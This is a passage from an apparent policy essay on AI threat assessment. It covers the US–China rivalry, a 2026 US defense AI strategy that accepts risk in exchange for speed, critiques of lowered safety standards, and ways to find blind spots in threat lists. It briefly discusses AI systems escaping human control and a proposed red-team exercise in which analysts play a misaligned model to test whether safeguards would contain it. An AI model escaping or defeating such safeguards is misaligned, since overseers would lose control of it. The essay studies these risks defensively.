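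Another objection is that one country's security is not the same as international security. Suppose the United States seemed close to building an AI system that could neutralize China's defenses. American assessors might record a stronger position in models and a lower threat. But China might decide that attacking now was safer than waiting, which would leave both countries in more danger. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like threats to another. Domain ratings don't capture this danger unless assessors also consider how a rival will interpret each improvement.

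The best reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, attributes technological competition to the different world orders that the United States and China want, and changing the metaphor would not remove that disagreement. Some critics of the race story accept part of this. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, agrees that the competition is real, and Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having. An official who hoped to negotiate limits on military AI would need to know what China could build as much as one who hoped to outpace China.

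Rivalry therefore belongs in a threat assessment, but the assessment should not assume that every threat to one country benefits the other. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five races between the United States and China, including a "race to the bottom" in which both cut corners on safety and risk misuse, accidental escalation or loss of control. It recommends sharing information about AI incidents with China while continuing to compete. Assessors could support such decisions by recording whether each threat would harm one country or both. For example, China might gain from an American chip shortage, but it has good reason to help prevent an AI system from escaping everyone's control.

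### Harms a government causes itself

Racing can also lead a government to lower its own safety standards. In January 2026 the American Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy which, as CNAS quotes it, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would treat obstacles in testing and evaluation as operational risks. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he created a team that can waive requirements not set by statute.

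Military systems can do great harm without enemy action. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. The Annual Threat Assessment would be an odd place to discuss this danger, because American intelligence agencies mainly study foreign threats.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that lowering standards to compete with China could weaken the United States. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought technical experts should measure risks and a democratic society should decide how much risk to accept. No society has set such limits for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and AI safety organizations have filled the gap with vague standards of their own, using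 the supposed race with China to justify rapid adoption. The armed forces may then rely on commercial models that fail unpredictably and give attackers new ways into military networks.

Traditional engineering standards are much more specific. One widely used scale has four safety levels, based on how often a system fails when someone needs it. The strictest allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses, and the loosest allows up to one in 10. A promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" can't be checked this way.

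The criticism also applies to much of the work on loss of control. Khlaaf and Myers West regard many of its scenarios as speculative and argue that general tests can't show whether a system is safe for a particular job. They note that aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. This argument is persuasive for a targeting system but less helpful for a general-purpose model, which people will use for jobs that nobody listed beforehand. Their doubts about what AI can do also look less justified now, at least for hacking.

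A fair reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that delay can also do harm. If a new system would stop more incoming missiles than the existing one, soldiers may die while engineers finish testing it. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways, but a commander choosing between two imperfect options still needs some way to compare them.

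Hegseth's policy leaves some checks in place. CNAS reports that the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to develop standard methods for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. The act also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI before they buy it. Hegseth's team can't waive these duties because they are set by law, but officials could carry them out badly.

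Accepting more risk for speed is therefore not always a mistake. But to claim that one risk outweighs another, the department has to compare them, so it should estimate both for each important system. Someone outside the department should then check the estimates. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be a natural choice.

### Finding the blind spots

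The simplest remedy is an "other" category where analysts could record misfits, such as a shortage of cooling water for data centers. If no one were responsible for it, it would soon become a list of problems that nobody was working on, so one office should review the entries every few months and decide whether each needs its own heading, belongs under an existing one or can be dropped. The category can hold only threats that someone has already noticed, and it would not have helped with DeepSeek.

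Assessors could also check the domains against a second taxonomy that sorts risks by type of harm, as the MIT repository's does, or by the source of the harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AI systems. These cover loss of control, accidents and the dangers of competition, which the five-domain list tends to miss. Crossing the four sources with the five domains gives 20 combinations. If assessors have listed no threats under one of them, such as organizational failures in electric power, they should check whether the danger is really absent. But both lists contain only categories people have already thought of, so both can miss the same threat.

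Of these remedies, only outside challenge directly tests assumptions. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend a permanent devil's advocate for policymakers and red teams that plan as a rival would. A red team of engineers, told to build a leading model with the chips DeepSeek had, might well have thought of tailoring the software to those chips. CNAS proposes a similar exercise for loss of control, in which a red team plays a misaligned model to test whether the agency's safeguards would contain it.

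| Blind spot | "Other" category | Second taxonomy | Outside challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Provides a place for it, but no specialists | Gives it a heading | Tests whether safeguards would work |
| A surprise like R1 | Little help | Little help | May expose the false assumption |
| Cooling water | Useful until it has its own heading | May record the harm but miss the cause | Depends on who takes part |
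| Lowered safety standards | Useful only if staff may criticize their own government | Covers it under organizational failures | Useful if the challengers are independent |

Outside challenge often fails too. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that people who don't know a rival well tend to play it as if it were their own side. Officials can also get used to someone whose job is to disagree. Langan Riekhof and Lin mention that Israel's intelligence services have long had a unit to argue against the prevailing view, yet the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, is among their examples of surprise.

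They therefore want reviews of past surprises to cover the people who received warnings as well as those who failed to give them. A review of the R1 case would cover what officials did after OpenAI told them its lead was only four to six months. If the officials changed nothing, a better list of threats would probably not have helped.
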